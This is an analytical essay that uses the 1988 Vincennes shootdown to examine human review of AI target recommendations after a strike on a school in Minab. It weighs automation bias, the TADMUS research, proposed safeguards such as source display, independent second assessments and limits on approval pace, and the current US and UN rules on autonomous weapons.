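The most important difference is the time available to check a target. Admiral Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that a captain under fire cannot double-check everything. The planners of a war that their own government chose to start cannot make that defense. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste when responding to an attack. The Vincennes case therefore does little to excuse Minab, and it provides little evidence about how people behave when they have time to check.

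A planned campaign can still leave reviewers as short of time as Rogers was if its target list is long enough. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the one remaining member of CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had worked without a break through the previous 48 hours to review 1,000 targets, each would have received less than three minutes, compared with the 3 minutes and 40 seconds Rogers had for one aircraft. A team of ten would have had almost half an hour for each. In fact, no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require it. Other people also reviewed targets, some of them well before the war.

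Even a review that catches most errors can let many through when the list is long. Suppose one entry in 200 is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. A list of 1,000 would have five wrong entries, and one would get through. Over the 13,000 targets that the White House counted in the first 38 days, 13 would get through. Reviewers would also have correctly approved nearly every entry they saw, which would prepare them poorly to notice one that is a school. People who almost never see a wrong recommendation may well look less carefully than the West Point cadets did, although the experiment on those cadets didn't test this. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

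Some people draw the opposite lesson from the Vincennes, that people should trust the machine more. The distinction between measured and inferred evidence matters most for this argument. The ship's radar measured altitude correctly, whereas a person or a machine has to infer a classification. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. The general who disclosed this blamed the training data. The accuracy of a radar in 1988 is not evidence of how far planners should trust such a program's classifications.

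The ability to ask questions separates the cases less than it first seems. Wood and colleagues describe how Palantir advertises another of its products, MetaConstellation, as letting users ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs, so a planner may not be stuck with an unexplained score. But a planner who asked why the Minab site was on the list would probably have learned that the database recorded it as an IRGC facility, much as Rogers would have learned from Lustig that an operator believed the aircraft was an F-14. In both cases a useful answer had to come from another source, such as the flight schedule that a sailor on the Vincennes misread in the dark or the Minab school's own website.

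### Does criticism of one system apply to another?

Wood and colleagues would object to much of this comparison and much of the debate around it. Their paper, dated two days before the strike, argues that "AI" covers so many kinds of military software that a criticism of one will not always apply to others, and that people should name the system they mean instead of saying "AI" where they can. For instance, bias about how people look is a serious worry with facial recognition but hardly arises with software that transcribes and summarizes radio traffic. They think target recommenders raise a special problem because these systems let people hand over the morally weighty choice of whom to attack, which software that only processes intelligence does much less.

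On a strict reading, the Vincennes case falls outside the subject of AI target recommendation, which is a problem for anyone who cites it as a precedent. Under the definition that Wood and colleagues adopt, an AI system learns from data and improves its own behavior, and nobody claims that Aegis did that in 1988. Aegis didn't recommend the target either.

The public argument over Minab is also good evidence for their complaint. Much of it was about whether "AI" was to blame, and it often focused on Claude because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarreled in public. Officials later described failures in a database from the 1980s, a tool that wasn't connected to that database, and an expectation about what Maven would check. An inquiry limited to the language model could have cleared it without finding any of these failures.

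But a criticism of how people used an older system can also apply to a newer one, even if the technology is different. The F-14 label was harmful because people had stopped treating it as somebody's guess, and that can happen with a modern database as easily as with a 1980s radar console. Wood and colleagues leave room for this argument when they write that the context of use usually matters more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible, although they set context aside for length. They also concede that an intelligence system and a target recommender may make exactly the same mistakes.

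A sensible way to test the comparison is to identify what went wrong on the Vincennes and look for the same failures in the other system. If the leaked account is right, people at Minab also treated a human-assigned label as fact. The Vincennes shootdown also involved a sailor contradicting a correct measurement, which did not happen at Minab. Opinio Juris raises the concern that habitual use of such software makes civilian harm normal. The shootdown offers no evidence on this because it was a single event in a crew's first battle.

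The Vincennes precedent is hardest to apply to Lavender. A reviewer can look up an aircraft's altitude or whether a playground is present. But if the press accounts are accurate, Lavender estimates whether a person is dangerous from whom he calls and how often he moves, and a reviewer who doubts that estimate may have no single reading to check it against.

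## What the case supports about the design and use of AI aids

After the shootdown, Congress funded a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. It is the closest thing to an experimental test of what would have helped the crew. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly) traces the program to the Vincennes and to the 1987 attack on USS Stark. The Stark's crew did too little about a real attacker, while the Vincennes's crew shot down a harmless aircraft. An aid that only made captains slower to fire would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm on the Stark.

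*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports baseline tests in which experienced officers worked through tense simulated peacekeeping missions close to shore. The Navy's existing systems did not support these officers well, which counts against the idea that the Vincennes simply had weak console operators.

The researchers then built a prototype display with six modules that combined raw data, so officers had less to work out in their heads. It showed a track's history, the evidence for and against each possible identity, and the timing of possible responses. For Flight 655, the history would have shown a steady climb. The evidence for an F-14 would have included one military code and the silence on the radio, and the evidence against it would have included the climb and the position inside an air corridor. The timing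 display would have shown how long Rogers could wait before he lost the option to fire.

Morrison and colleagues based the display on two theories of how officers already think: recognition, as in Klein's model, and explanation-based reasoning, in which people fit the evidence into a story and then judge it. A track history helps officers recognize a climb, which a single altitude figure doesn't show. A list of contrary evidence helps them judge their current story by showing what it leaves out. Neither feature depends on scenario fulfillment being the right diagnosis.

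The main results appeared in a 1998 volume edited by Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, credit that volume with showing that the training and the display each had an effect on their own, and they set out a plan to test the two together. In one experiment from this research, the training significantly changed how well teams performed, but the level of stress, which was the program's subject, had no conclusive effect. The laboratory stress may have been too mild, because the participants were in no danger, or stress may matter less than the psychologists had told Congress.

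TADMUS is good evidence that the Navy could improve on its 1988 displays, but weaker evidence about AI target recommendation. Its display was meant to help officers interpret accurate sensor data. At Minab, where the data were stored, a display that neatly arranged the evidence for "IRGC facility" might have made the old label more convincing.

### Show the evidence and its source

One proposal is that AI aids should show each recommendation together with the evidence for it and the source of that evidence. The argument from the Vincennes is that the F-14 tag appeared on the large screens without any sign of its origin. If the tag had shown that it rested on a single military reply, someone might have asked about it.

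Experiments give this proposal limited support. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed the research and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias. Effort spent on verification did help, making people less complacent about wrong recommendations. They therefore favor explanations that push users to check for themselves.

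Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but they cut the time people took and often improved accuracy. The benefits depended heavily on context.

Accuracy can improve while automation bias gets worse. Suppose an aid gives the right advice on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and explanations make people more willing to follow the aid's advice whether it is right or wrong.

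| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 900 | 720 | 855 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 780 | 895 |

The explanations produce 115 more correct decisions and 20 more cases in which someone makes an error by following the aid. That would be a good trade in many jobs, but in target recommendation it depends on the errors, because wrongly attacking a school and wrongly passing over a missile battery are not equally bad. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation makes such a system safer.

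One reply to this objection is that explanations differ from sources. An explanation gives reasons for the software's conclusion, and a fluent one can persuade people of something false. A source is a record of who entered a fact, when, and from what observation. The entry "Military site, entered before 2017, not updated since" contains no argument, and a reviewer can see from it what to check. The experiments on explanations neither refute nor support the case for showing sources.

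*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between following an automated cue without looking at readily available contrary evidence (weak automation bias) and following it despite knowing about that evidence (strong automation bias). Putting the evidence next to the aid's verdict should help with the weak form, since the user no longer has to look for it, but can do little about the strong form.

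Lustig's failure to check his own readout resembled the weak form, except that he followed a cue from colleagues. This suggests a limit to the proposal, because displaying evidence helps only if the operator reads it. The article also associates the weak form with operator negligence, so a system that displays everything could make it easier to blame an operator who missed one line.

### Get an independent second assessment

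The people on the Vincennes who remembered the aircraft descending were not independent witnesses, and a separate crew on USS Sides judged it harmless. Both facts suggest that someone else should assess a target before an attack, preferably using different data and without hearing the first conclusion.

The benefit depends on how independent the second assessment is. In the last section's example, a list of 13,000 targets had 65 wrong entries, and reviewers missed 20% of them, so 13 got through. Suppose a second reviewer also misses 20%. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same wrong entry only 4% of the time, and fewer than three get through. But suppose 15% of the wrong entries show no sign of error in the database that both reviewers use. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but both now miss about 15% of the wrong entries, so about 10 get through, and the second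 reviewer has doubled the work to prevent about three errors instead of ten.

The same problem applies to a second AI system. If two programs read the old label from the same database, their agreement adds very little, even if different companies built them. A reviewer who opened a recent satellite image or the school's website would be slower but far more useful.

Romeo and Conti's finding on verification supports the proposal for a second assessor only indirectly, since it concerns how hard a person checks, not whether a second person checks. The Vincennes evidence is mixed. The cruiser's several checkers relied on one another, and Carlson judged the aircraft more accurately but did not report his assessment. A second assessor therefore needs a duty to report, probably before learning what the first one decided.

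The main objection to a second assessment is that it takes time in self-defense. The specialists on the USS Sides recognized the airliner's civilian code slightly too late to prevent the shootdown. On a ship under attack, a second assessment is realistic only if it runs at the same time as the first and the captain can fire without waiting for it. The objection hardly applies when planners have had a target on a list for years.

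### Practice with wrong advice

A year of training had not exposed the weakness in the Vincennes crew's reporting, and crews in Aegis trials could tell when a test was about to start. These facts support training and testing people by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, at moments they can't predict and while they have other work to do.

TADMUS supports the general idea that training can improve these decisions. It produced the experiments behind the 1998 volume and led to the Integrated Trainer, an interactive system that McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe as self-paced and meant to teach air warfare facts and procedures. But training people to make better tactical decisions isn't the same as training them to catch a machine's mistakes. The West Point results don't settle whether training helps with that, since nobody could show that it was why the cadets did better.

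A serious objection to training crews with some wrong recommendations concerns how many should be wrong. If a real system errs once in 200 recommendations, an exercise with the same error rate would bore trainees and teach them almost nothing about errors. If instructors make one recommendation in five wrong, trainees get plenty of practice but may learn to distrust a good system. A crew that continued to overrule the system at that rate in service would reject 200 of every 1,000 recommendations, and at least 195 of those would be right. Rejecting a correct warning of an attack like the one on the USS Stark could get the crew killed.

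Instructors can reduce this problem by telling trainees how often the real system fails and by drilling particular kinds of failure, such as a label based on one old observation or a transponder reply from the wrong aircraft. Trainees who learn to recognize the signs of these failures can become more suspicious of recommendations that show them without becoming more suspicious of all recommendations. It is much harder to know whether they would still notice the signs under fire, given that TADMUS had trouble finding any effect of stress.

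The proposal is stronger as a test than as training. An armed force that says a human approves every strike could measure that human control by planting wrong entries in its exercises and counting how many the reviewers approve. If they approved nearly all the planted errors, their approval would be a formality, regardless of the written procedures.

### Limit the pace or the number of approvals

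Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in warfare. According to Eurasia Review's *AI On Track To ‘Crowd Out’ Human Decision-Making In Warfare*, he said it was shortening the time between finding a target and striking it, and letting forces attack an unprecedented number of targets each day. An obvious response is to set a minimum time for each approval or limit the number of approvals each reviewer can give.

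The Vincennes case, often cited as evidence that hurried people approve bad attacks, supports that premise only in part. When Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, the delay made his information worse because false reports of a descent came in while he waited. Waiting did not help while the same people kept repeating their mistake, but a delay long enough for the Sides to report the civilian code would probably have saved the airliner.

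The case also provides no evidence about the effects of reviewing many targets, because Rogers had only one aircraft to judge. The argument for limiting how many targets a person reviews comes from campaigns such as the one in Iran, and from the finding that effort spent on verification reduces complacency. Verification takes time, so a reviewer with three minutes for each target can't do much of it.

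A limit on how fast reviewers can approve targets would be less of a burden than its opponents might fear. If each approval had to take at least ten minutes, a reviewer working ten hours could approve 60 targets in a day. A force that wanted to strike 1,000 targets on the first day would need 17 such reviewers, or fewer if they started a week early. Meeting the limit is mostly a matter of having enough staff, which would be harder for a command with only one person left on its civilian-harm team.

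Self-defense is again the main objection to a minimum review time, and here it is decisive, because no rule can slow an incoming missile. Any minimum would have to exempt responses to an attack. Commanders would then have a reason to describe more of their strikes as responses, and the argument over who threatened whom on 3 July 1988 shows how hard such descriptions are to check. A reviewer could also meet the minimum without thinking about the target, by doing something else for ten minutes and then approving it. The rule would work best together with a requirement to record what the reviewer checked.

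### What the rules ask

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The international lawyer Sari (2026) still cites the version dated 25 January 2023 in a paper on target selection. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also asks for realistic testing, trained operators and controls that operators can readily understand. None of these provisions requires a second assessment or limits the number of approvals.

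The directive covers some systems that only recommend targets, because it includes semi-autonomous weapons, in which software may point out or rank targets but an operator selects them. A recommender built into a ship's combat system would fit that description. A planning tool such as Maven fits much less easily. The directive is about weapon systems, and it defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which an analyst working through a target list at headquarters does not do.

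The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems, to reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls for testing and for methods and data sources that defense personnel can audit. But it isn't legally binding.

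The newest text is a report from the UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a set of elements for a future instrument. According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. On an ordinary reading, that description excludes software that proposes a target and waits for a person to choose. Sari makes the same point in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), calling the capacity to select a target without human intervention the core of the definition.

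The boundary between target recommenders and autonomous weapons is not entirely clear. Earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be functionally integrated, but the final text requires only that they operate together. Sari argues on EJIL:Talk! that a sensor or an analytical program could now count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can feed data to one. If so, some recommenders would count because of the network they belong to. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

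According to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told delegates preparing for the next conference that the report requires control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and an understanding of how a system will be used and what its effects will be. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last two bear directly on whether an aid shows its evidence and where that evidence came from.

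Negotiators also removed a requirement that a human verify a target selected by AI before a strike, according to The Washington Post, as relayed by the Ukrainian agency UNN in *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. This requirement would have been the nearest thing in the text to a required second assessment. The negotiated report still affirms human control, but the removal leaves states much freer to decide what that control involves.

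GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, had dealt with automation bias more directly, in clauses that also covered training and realistic simulation. The draft presented even these as measures that states would take "in addition to their legal obligations". In March 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots, in *Box IV*, asked the group to delete that phrase so that the measures would become legal requirements. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegation at another session wanted the testing clause to mention realistic simulations because tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat. The auditors had drawn a similar lesson about Aegis in 1988.

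The table compares the three documents with the four proposals.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration | UN talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show evidence and its source | Partly, through controls that operators can understand | Partly, through auditable methods and data | Weakly, since explainability and traceability are gone |
| Independent second assessment | No | No | No, after the cut to human verification |
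| Practice with wrong advice | Realistic tests and training, but not wrong advice as such | Training against automation bias | Clauses on bias, training and simulation in the 2025 draft |
| Limit on approvals per reviewer | No | No | No |
| Systems that only recommend | Some, as parts of weapons | Yes | Mostly not |
| Legal force | Binds the Pentagon as policy | None | None so far |

The UN elements are still not law. In November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but not that it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend its legal form. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works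 by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a result.

Some governments also deny that the phrase about human judgment adds anything to existing law. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records an earlier American objection that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a legal requirement. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. If these views prevail, a state could satisfy the text with a procedure much like the one on the Vincennes, where a captain turned a key based on reports he had not checked.

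The definition also produces an odd result for this case. The chair said that a system's capabilities matter, not its main purpose. A ship's combat system that can fire automatically might therefore meet the definition even when the captain makes the decision himself. Maven would probably fall outside it as long as people approve the targets. Even the ban the Red Cross wants on autonomous weapons that directly target people might not cover Lavender if an operator approves each name.

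The chair's reading does limit how general that approval can be. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets. If they approve only a category, such as missile batteries, and a weapon system then decides which ones to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon under the definition. This distinction doesn't depend on how carefully anyone examined the targets.
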